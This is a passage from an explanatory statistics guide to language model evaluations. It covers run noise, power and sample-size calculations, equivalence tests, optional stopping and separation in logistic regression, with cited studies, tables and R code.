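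Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. These were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview had used in training. Each combination ran at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, making twelve configurations. Ten passes of each gave 60,000 runs.

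Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Here are four of the twelve, with the value of v that each standard deviation implies:

| Configuration | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest pass | Implied v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, temperature 1 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 28.8%, 32.4% | 0.05 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1 | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 31.6%, 37.0% | 0.11 |
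| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 points | 60.6%, 66.6% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8%, 25.2% | 0.16 |

The standard deviation is more useful than the range for judging a published improvement, because the range grows with the number of passes. For ten passes, the range averages about three standard deviations. The median standard deviation across the twelve configurations is 1.5 points. At that level, two single passes by the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. A 2-point gain based on a single pass of each agent is therefore weak evidence that the new agent is better.

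Bjarnason and colleagues also examined how runs on the same task diverged. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs typically differed by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, until one wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code and the other that it would "check" the source. The first searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

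They expect longer tasks to amplify this noise. Longer tasks give runs more opportunities to diverge, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, however much the runs diverge. Longer tasks will make scores noisier only if more of them have success rates near 50%. In the study, temperature 0 delayed the first difference between runs but didn't reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six comparisons.

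### How many passes are enough?

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many passes each agent needs for 80% power at the 5% level. They used the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their experiment:

| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
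| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers agree with the formula above. A pass over 500 tasks has a standard deviation of √(v/500), so a standard deviation of 0.015 means v is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The *Measuring all the noises* rule of thumb also gives 0.11 for an agent that scores 34%. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes about 4,400 runs per agent, or nine passes (8.8 rounded up). A 1-point difference takes about 17,700 runs, or 36 passes.

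The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Every pass used the same tasks, so the standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of tasks. Nine passes can show that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but a claim about software issues in general needs more data, possibly from more tasks instead of more passes. The section "Do the conclusions hold only for the tasks tested?" covers how to divide a budget between tasks and passes.

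The standard deviations are also rough, because each comes from only ten totals. For one configuration with an observed value of 1.5, a 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the number of passes needed to detect a 2-point difference could range from 5 to 30. The largest value, 1.8, is suspiciously high. If runs are independent, an agent that averages 22.3% can have a standard deviation of at most 1.86, which it reaches only if all 500 tasks are equally hard for it. Either chance inflated the 1.8 or something affected many tasks within the same pass. Bjarnason and colleagues could estimate v much more precisely from the per-task success counts they already have.

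The calculation assumes that the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which matters most for the smallest entries in the table. Someone who makes two passes with each agent and runs an ordinary t-test on the four totals has to estimate the standard deviation from those totals alone. With a true difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, that test has about 45% power rather than 80%. A binomial regression on the task-level counts largely avoids the problem because it calculates the variance from the success rates.

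### Do published comparisons have enough power?

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to "agent evolution" methods, which leave the language model unchanged but repeatedly rewrite its prompt, its stored notes or the software around it, keeping the versions that score higher. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one repetition of the method.

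Each repetition of one of these methods produces a new prompt, so scores vary because some prompts are better than others and because the same prompt scores differently each time the agent uses it. The formula therefore uses the sum of the two variances. Zeng and colleagues estimated both from a total of 1,030 repetitions of seven methods. To detect a true lead of 3.4 points, an evaluator would have to repeat each method about 5 times on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, and 23 times on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. A quarter of the published leads were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take 181 repetitions. With one repetition each, the top scorer among four methods was the best method 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess.

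These estimates of how many runs the published claims needed are probably too low, because the formula requires the true lead, and leads published after a single noisy run tend to be larger than the true one.

Card and colleagues had given the same warning for an earlier generation of language models. They examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which researchers claimed new records. On MRPC, where models judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, the test set had 1,725 items and the minimum detectable improvement over the best model was about 1.6 points. The papers that claimed records reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. Two other GLUE tests were also too small to detect the improvements claimed on them, while the larger tests were big enough. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons had adequate power. They suggested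 enlarging the weakest tests or retiring them.

Their calculation concerns task noise, because the models of that time usually gave one fixed answer to each item. Evaluators of current models who want to generalize beyond the test set have to account for both task noise and run noise.

### Power by simulation

The formulas assume equal numbers of runs on every task and enough runs for the normal approximation to hold. Real designs often violate both assumptions. In the earlier example with unequal runs, Model A had 40 of its 60 runs on the easy task and Model B had 40 of its 60 on the hard one. This design doubles each model's runs from the original design but raises power only from about 24% to 27%. Splitting each model's 60 runs evenly between the tasks would give 42%. The uneven split is less effective because the model with fewer runs on a task limits how precisely the two models can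 be compared on that task.

Those figures still rely on the normal approximation, which is rough when a cell with ten runs and a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of containing no successes at all. Simulation avoids the approximation. The evaluator invents the true success rates, generates thousands of artificial data sets from them, and analyses each one exactly as planned for the real data. The power is the proportion of data sets that give a significant result. This R code does it for the unequal design:

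```
d <- expand.grid(model = c("A", "B"), task = factor(1:3))
d$p <- c(0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9)
d$n <- c(10, 40, 10, 10, 40, 10)

one_test <- function() {
  d$y <- rbinom(6, d$n, d$p)
  fit <- glm(cbind(y, n - y) ~ model + task,
             family = binomial, data = d)
  drop1(fit, test = "Chisq")["model", "Pr(>Chi)"]
}

set.seed(1)
mean(replicate(5000, one_test()) < 0.05)
```

The second line holds the assumed success rates and the third the number of runs in each cell, in the order A and B on Task 1, A and B on Task 2, and so on. Changing the third line tests a different design. An evaluator who plans to use Tukey's correction should put it inside the function, so that the simulation counts only differences that remain significant after the correction. Card and colleagues also require the estimate to have the right sign, so that a significant result in favour of the worse model doesn't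 count as a success.

The number of simulated data sets limits how precisely power can be estimated. *A power analysis framework*, a paper on experiments in controlling disease-carrying insects, used 1,000 data sets per design and notes that this gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points when the true power is 80%. With 5,000, the margin is about 1.1 points.

Choosing the success rates is the hard part. Arnold, Hogan and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation methods to estimate design power*, a guide for health researchers, estimate the background variation from existing data and then add the effect they want to detect. For a language model evaluation, a pilot or an older model's published success counts can supply the spread of task difficulty. In a small pilot with three runs per task, many tasks will show 0% or 100% by luck, and a simulation that uses those rates directly will have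 too little run noise. It's safer to draw the rates from a smooth distribution with the same average and the same v. If the planned analysis treats tasks as random effects, the tutorial by Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, shows how to run the equivalent simulation in R.

Arnold and colleagues recommend checking the code by setting the effect to zero and running it again, ideally 10,000 times. In the code above, that means giving both models the same success rate on each task. About 5% of the tests should then be significant. A rate well above 5% points to a mistake in the code, or to a test that produces too many false positives with so few runs.

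## What does a non-significant difference show?

Model B's lead of 13.3 points in the worked example had a p-value of 0.21. This does not show that the two models perform equally well, because an experiment of this size would miss a real advantage of about that size roughly three times in four. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. Here they are also compatible with differences throughout the 95% interval, from −7 to +34 points.

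### Reading the interval

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested whether expectations about biology distract language models from a logic problem. Each of its 48 tasks presents conflicting reports from 12 laboratories. Some laboratories have recorded every increase as a decrease and vice versa, and the model has to identify them. The best answer satisfies 23 of 24 constraints. A rival answer satisfies 22 but fits the expected biology better in one version of the text. A neutral version removes that advantage without changing the logic.

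In a separate comparison, Zeevi and colleagues added a sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. Each model attempted each version of each task once.

| Model | Change to the text | Tasks solved, of 48 | Change in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Neutral biology | 31 to 37 | +12.5 (−4.2 to 29.2) | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Added sentence | 42 to 41 | −2.1 (−14.6 to 10.4) | 1.00 |
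| Claude Opus 5 | Neutral biology | 13 to 38 | +52.1 (33.3 to 68.8) | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Added sentence | 21 to 44 | +47.9 (31.2 to 64.6) | below 0.001 |

Claude Opus 5 clearly did better with both changes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the neutral text might have slightly lowered the success rate or raised it by almost 30 points. Even the p-value of 1.00 doesn't show that the added sentence had no effect, since the interval includes both a 10-point gain and a 14-point loss.

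The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions gave different results. A p-value of 0.21 with a net gain of six tasks implies 16 such tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 only in the neutral version and five only in the other. Sixteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 21% of the time. A comparison this noisy reaches 80% power only for changes of about 23 points or more.

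Zeevi and colleagues are right to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is less sensitive to the wording than Claude Opus 5, but the evidence for this is the difference between the two models' gains from the neutral text. The gains differ by about 40 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 64 if the errors in the two gains are independent. A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other don't establish the conclusion, because the two effects could still be similar.

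### Testing for equivalence

Suppose a company wants to switch to a cheaper model and doesn't care about differences smaller than 3 percentage points. An *equivalence test* can support the claim that the true difference is below 3 points. The evaluator chooses a *margin*, here 3 points, and runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a difference of −3 points or lower, and the other whether they rule out +3 or higher. If the data rule out both, the evaluator can conclude that the models are equivalent within 3 points.

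A shortcut is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, which matches the two tests because the interval leaves out 5% on each side. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because claiming equivalence requires both to succeed. In the worked example the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +30 points, so the data can't establish equivalence within any margin an evaluator would care about.

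Equivalence takes many runs to establish. If the two models are truly equal, the estimate can land too far out on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of failure on each. That replaces the 0.84 in the power formula with 1.28:

N ≈ 2v × (1.645 + 1.28)²/m² ≈ 17.1 × v/m²

where m is the margin as a proportion, and N and v have the same meaning as in the power formula.

| Margin | Runs per arm, v = 0.25 | Runs per arm, v = 0.11 |
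|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 190 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 750 |
| 3 points | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| 1 point | 43,000 | 19,000 |

These figures apply only if the true difference is exactly zero. If it is 1 point, establishing equivalence within 3 points at v = 0.25 takes about 7,700 runs per arm instead of 4,800, because the true difference is only 2 points from the nearer edge of the margin. A company that only needs to rule out the new model being worse by 3 points or more can use a *non-inferiority test*, which takes about 3,400 runs per arm if the models are equal.

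Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored in less memory, usually by rounding its numbers) performs as well as the original. None had a margin set in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second on 8.5%. Singh calculates that a test of equivalence within 2 points would need 2,730 problems at that rate of disagreement.

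Singh's formula uses 0.84 where a two-sided margin needs 1.28, so 2,730 problems give 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,800 problems.

### Choosing the margin

An equivalence claim can only be interpreted with its margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models that could solve a reasonable share of the puzzles passed the equivalence test, but four of them also had a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. These results are consistent because a real difference can fall inside the margin. For a reader who cares about a difference of 4 points, a 10-point margin is too wide.

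*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale by noting that it is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, which was also the smallest effect that would have supported the rival explanation. As the paper notes, that makes the test poor at separating the two explanations. The test also relied on only three run-level averages per condition.

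The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise it is easy to find one just wide enough to contain the interval.

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

A significant result from a small experiment can also be misleading. Suppose a new prompt raises the success rate by 3 points, and an evaluator tests it with 100 runs per arm at success rates near 50%. The standard error of the difference is 7.1 points, so an estimate must be at least 13.9 points in either direction to be significant, which happens about 7% of the time. Every significant estimate is therefore more than four times the size of the true effect, and about one in eight has the wrong sign, so the better prompt looks worse.

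Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these *Type M* (magnitude) and *Type S* (sign) errors. They define the *exaggeration ratio* as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For a true effect of 3 points near 50% success, larger experiments quickly reduce both errors:

| Runs per arm | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Share with the wrong sign |
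|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 16.8 points | 5.6 | 12% |
| 500 | 16% | 7.8 points | 2.6 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 5.7 points | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 4,400 | 80% | 3.4 points | 1.1 | about one in a million |

Wrong signs are a serious problem only when power is below about 10%, but exaggeration is considerable at any power below 50%.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research suggests such differences rarely exceed 1 or 2 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and exaggerate the effect about eightfold on average.

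The assumed true effect should come from outside the experiment, as in a power calculation. An evaluator testing a prompt could use the gains measured for similar prompts in larger evaluations.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum worthwhile size. That test is better when tiny effects don't matter, but it doesn't prevent exaggeration, because it too has a threshold that only large estimates pass.

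### Adding runs until the result is significant

If an evaluator gets p = 0.08, adds fifty runs and tests again, the second test creates another chance of a false positive, just as comparing more models does. A false positive also ends the experiment, so no later runs can correct it.

In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that testing accumulating data ten times raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Success-or-failure data behave the same way. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated flips of a fair coin, testing after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. At least one test wrongly indicated a biased coin in 16.5% of the simulations. With no limit on the number of tests, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011),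 in *False-Positive Psychology*, made this kind of flexibility a central concern in psychology. Repeated testing is at least as easy in language model evaluation, where another fifty runs may take a few minutes.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If the result is unclear, the evaluator can treat the first experiment as a pilot, run a new, larger one, and test only the new data.

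A *group sequential design* allows several planned tests by making each one stricter. McPherson found that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Two standard designs divide the false-positive risk differently across the tests. With five equally spaced tests, Pocock's design requires a z-value of 2.41 at each test, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires 4.56 at the first, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. An evaluation using O'Brien and Fleming's design rarely stops very early, but its last test is almost as sensitive as an ordinary one.

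Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied their own sequential design to about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. With a false-positive limit of 10%, it reduced the average experiment length from 14 days to about 8. Their design could also stop an experiment that looked unlikely to succeed. They warn that continuing to collect data after such a stop makes a false positive more likely. Experiments that stop early for success also tend to overestimate the effect, for the same reason that significant results from small experiments do.

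Other methods allow a test after every run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis of no difference, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's winnings are called an *e-value*. A bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game, so an evaluator can stop and claim a difference whenever the winnings reach $20. In the coin simulation, one such method gave false positives 3.1% of the time.

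The matching intervals are called *confidence sequences*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) develops them for benchmark scores. With 95% probability, the true score lies inside the interval at every point in the evaluation, whereas an ordinary interval has that guarantee only at a number of runs chosen in advance. Confidence sequences are therefore wider. Perini and colleagues consider these methods too cautious for experiments with a deadline, because the methods also guard against tests that nobody will run.

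An evaluator can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever the p-value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 points wide. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, this rule would have avoided 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. Stopping on width creates less bias than stopping on the p-value, because the width depends much less on which model happens to be ahead. When successes are very rare, the estimate can look precise too soon, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail all of its first fifty runs. The tool therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

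### Does promising money help a language model?

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, report a null result from a much larger experiment. Economists often pay people to do tedious tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table, to study how pay affects effort. Belotti and colleagues gave eight such tasks to 23 language models. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Two more repeated these statements and also told the model it was a human participant. A fifth, neutral prompt mentioned neither.

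Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt, for 3,680 runs per prompt and 18,400 in total. The analysis used a binomial logit with model and task fixed effects and an effect for each prompt, and applied Tukey's correction to the ten pairs of prompts. The prompts' average success rates ranged from 68.1% to 68.6%, and no pair differed significantly.

The abstract says that offering money "has no effect on LLM performance". The paper gives no intervals, but they can be calculated from its estimates and standard errors. Promising money instead of stating that there was none raised the log-odds of success by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.070, which gives a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.20 for the odds ratio. The standard error implies that p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, averages about 0.11. Multiplying the log-odds by this average gives a gain of 0.5 percentage points, with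 an interval of −1.0 to +2.0. Calculating the interval directly from the success rates that Belotti and colleagues publish for every cell gives almost the same range, −0.9 to +1.9. With the human persona, the estimated gain is zero, with an interval of about −1.5 to +1.5.

The experiment therefore excludes an average gain of more than about 2 points on these tasks. The 90% interval for the first comparison, −0.8 to +1.8, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but not one with a margin of 1. (Some of the printed p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible. One given as 1.04 should be 0.94. The intervals don't depend on them.)

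The estimates for individual models are much less precise. Each model had 160 runs per prompt, so its estimated effect has a margin of error of about 7 points. Without the human persona, the estimated effects ranged from −5.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to +7.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Their standard deviation was 3.3 points, and run noise alone should produce about 3.5, so there is no sign that the models responded differently. Real differences of 2 or 3 points between models could still go undetected with this much noise. For a single model on a single task with a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 points.

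Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that language models have no effort to adjust and are in effect always trying their hardest. The experiment doesn't establish this. Many of the models can reason for longer before answering, but they limited each response to 2,048 tokens and counted anything longer as a failure. A model that reasoned for longer when promised money might therefore not have succeeded more often. Belotti and colleagues also recorded how many tokens the models used, and comparing those counts between prompts would test the explanation more directly than comparing success rates.

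## What happens when a model always or never solves a task?

Every cell in the worked example has at least one success and one failure. Real evaluations have many cells with ten successes out of ten, or none, and these can drive an estimate in a logistic regression to infinity. Statisticians call this *separation*. Here is the worked example with an extra task that nobody solves and an extra model that solves nothing:

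| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 (reference) |
| Model B | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.811 |
| Model D | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −∞ |
| Task effect | 0 (reference) | 1.792 | 3.584 | −∞ | |

Model D has no observed successes, so the fitting equations require its expected successes to be zero. Any finite effect implies a success probability above zero, so the fit keeps improving as the effect falls, and no finite value fits best. The same happens to the effect of Task 4.

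Task 4 doesn't change the estimated difference between Models A and B on the logit scale. Once the task's effect is low enough, both models are almost certain to fail whatever the odds ratio between them, so the task provides no information about that ratio. Model B's effect stays at 0.811, with a standard error of 0.652. In percentage points, Task 4 counts as a tie, which lowers Model B's average lead from 13.3 to 10.0 points. The standard error falls in proportion, from 10.4 to 7.8, so the evidence for the lead is as strong as before.

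A single cell with no successes is usually harmless, but separation can occur even when every model and every task has both successes and failures. Suppose Model A solves the first task 0 times out of 10 and the second 5 times out of 10, while Model B solves them 5 and 10 times. The estimated odds ratio of Model B to Model A is infinite for each task alone and for both together. A single failure by Model B on the second task would make the combined estimate finite.

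Separation is most common in small data sets. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on analysing drug trials, simulated 10,000 trials at each of several sizes. The predictors completely separated successes from failures in 18% of the trials with 49 patients, 3.4% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. Separation can also occur in large data sets, because it depends on how the data are spread over the effects. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found infinite estimates in a regression on about 5.5 million observations. In an evaluation, including an interaction between model and prompt makes separation more likely, because it then occurs if a model fails every run under just one prompt.

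### Why the Wald test fails

When an estimate is infinite, software stops after some number of steps and reports the finite value it has reached. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives an example in which a logistic regression estimates basketball teams' strengths from their wins and losses. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R reported their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z-value of −0.02, and so a p-value of 0.98. The Wald test therefore gives no evidence that a team with no wins differs from one with 13 wins in 17 games.

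The standard error is so large because the variance of a log-odds estimate is about 1/[np(1 − p)], which goes to infinity as p approaches 0. Even while the estimate is finite, the standard error eventually grows faster than the estimate as a success rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a larger difference produces a smaller z-value. This is the *Hauck–Donner effect*. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) analyses the original example from 1977, in which one group has 25 successes in 100 and the other group's count varies. The last column below is the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is on the same scale as z.

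| Successes in the second group, of 100 | Wald z | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 90 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| 100 | near 0 | 12.3 |

The Wald statistic peaks at about 91 successes and then falls, while the likelihood-ratio statistic keeps rising. Yee proves that in a two-by-two table this decline requires an absolute log odds ratio of at least 2, or an odds ratio of about 7.4. The Wald test is therefore usually safe for comparing similar models, but not for comparing a very weak model with a strong one.

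The likelihood-ratio test still works because it uses only the likelihood's maximum value, which levels off as the estimate goes to infinity. For Model D against Model A, removing the model effect raises the deviance by 24.9, which gives p = 0.0000006. But *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) warns that the usual theory behind this p-value breaks down under separation. An exact calculation, shown below, gives p = 0.000015, so the likelihood-ratio test reaches the right conclusion here, but its p-value is about 25 times too small.

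Warnings are an unreliable way to find separation. Rusch and colleagues show an R regression with an odds ratio of almost nine million, a p-value of 0.98 and no warning. Stata usually detects the problem and by default drops the variables and observations responsible, which can change the set of tasks without the analyst intending it. In R, the detectseparation package lists the effects that are infinite:

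```
library(detectseparation)
update(fit, method = "detect_separation")
```

### What zero successes in ten runs can show

A model that fails all ten runs may still be able to solve the task. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which is 2.5% when p is 31%. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 31%. On Task 4, Model A's true rate could be 0% and Model B's 25%. Methods for computing a 95% interval disagree widely about this case:

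| Method | Interval for 0 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0% to 17% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 31% |

The normal-approximation interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 0%, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. The likelihood-ratio interval is also too short. A model with a true success rate of 20% fails ten runs in a row 11% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio interval then excludes the true rate.

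Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They drew true success rates evenly from 0% to 100% and generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With ten, a direct calculation for the same set-up gives about 77%. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the data, also missed the true rate too often. Wilson's interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every size, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

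Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the success rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. In R:

`qbeta(c(0.025, 0.975), 1 + s, 1 + n - s)`

For 6 successes in 10 runs, this gives 31% to 83%, the same as Wilson's method.

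The main simulation gives the Bayesian interval an advantage because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Wilson's interval did well without that built-in advantage, which makes it the simpler choice for a single cell.

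*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies the uniform prior to each task separately and averages the results. A task with s successes in n runs gets an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). In the worked example, this puts Model A at 44.4% and Model B at 55.6%, with an 87% probability that Model B is better. The estimated lead is 11.1 points instead of 13.3, because the prior multiplies every gap by n/(n + 2). With three runs per task, it would shrink a 10-point gap to 6. Most benchmarks have many very easy or very hard tasks, so such a strong pull towards 50% suits few of them.

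Hariri and colleagues prove that the method ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores. They found that this ranking settled sooner than one based on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On one maths competition, it took about 44 runs per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. This supports using the average, with or without a prior. They also advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. For 95% intervals of equal width, that rule is much stricter than a 5% test because it requires a p-value below about 0.006.

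### Firth's penalty

For regressions with infinite estimates, the most popular remedy is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the software maximizes

log-likelihood + ½ log |I|,

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine all the effects together. As an effect goes to infinity, the information falls to zero and the penalty outweighs any gain in fit. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the resulting estimates are always finite, provided that the regression has no redundant effects.

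The penalty works like adding imaginary runs to the data. For a single success rate, it adds half a success and half a failure, so 0 of 10 becomes 0.5 of 11, or 4.5%. In a larger regression, it adds the same amount for each effect, spread over the cells. In the original worked example, with two models and three tasks, the penalty lowers the odds ratio from 2.25 to about 2.1. R users can run `update(fit, method = "brglm_fit")` after loading the brglm2 package.

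The penalty pulls estimated success rates towards 50%, and Wald intervals can fail badly when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 10 runs, the penalized estimate and its standard error give an interval from 0.24% to 48%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all ten runs 99% of the time, and whenever that happens the interval will miss the true rate.

### Conditional and exact regression

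Conditional logistic regression takes each task's total number of successes as given and compares the models by how those successes are divided between them. Zero successes can be divided in only one way, so Task 4 drops out of the estimate and doesn't produce an infinite effect. With one run per model per task, the method uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) proposes a way to recover some information from the tasks on which they agree.

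Model D's effect remains infinite even with conditioning. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) shows that Stata's conditional command can stop after a few steps in such cases and print a meaningless estimate. Conditioning also assumes the same odds ratio on every task. If the ratio varies, the estimate approaches a weighted average of the tasks' ratios as the number of tasks grows, according to *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012).

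*Exact* logistic regression also takes the totals as given, but counts the possible arrangements instead of relying on a normal approximation. Models A and D together have 1, 4 and 8 successes on the first three tasks, all of them Model A's. If the models were equally good, the probability of that division would be

(10/20) × (210/4,845) × (45/125,970) = 0.0000077.

The second factor, for example, is the number of ways to choose 4 successes from Model A's ten runs, divided by the number of ways to choose 4 from all twenty. Doubling the product of the factors to allow for the opposite extreme gives the earlier p-value of 0.000015. The matching 95% interval has no upper limit, but it puts Model A's odds of success at no less than six times Model D's.

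For two models, R's built-in `mantelhaen.test` does this calculation with the option `exact = TRUE`. Larger comparisons can take a lot of computing. Exact tests also tend to be conservative, because small counts allow only a few possible p-values.

### Weak priors

A *weak prior* is a mild assumption that very large effects are unlikely. It keeps every estimate finite and leaves well-measured effects almost unchanged. Gelman and colleagues (2008) proposed a common choice, a Cauchy distribution, which puts most of its probability on small effects but leaves some for large ones. Unlike Firth's penalty, a prior can include outside knowledge, such as how an earlier version of the model performed.

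For a model that never succeeds, the prior largely determines the estimated success rate. After 0 successes in 10 runs, a uniform prior gives an average success rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, the counterpart of Firth's penalty, gives 4.5%. Rusch and colleagues mention the statistician Charles Geyer's view that neither penalties nor priors truly solve the problem of inference under separation. That seems right for Model D, where a finite estimate adds nothing to knowing that it failed every run, and an exact limit is more informative. Penalties and priors are more useful in a large regression where a few extreme cells would otherwise disrupt the output.

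### The bias from many task effects

Having few runs for each task effect can, in the extreme, cause separation. Less severely, it causes the bias described earlier, which exaggerates differences between models. Neyman and Scott showed in 1948 that this kind of bias can persist even in a very large data set. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the number of effects divided by the number of observations as a simple guide to the size of the bias.

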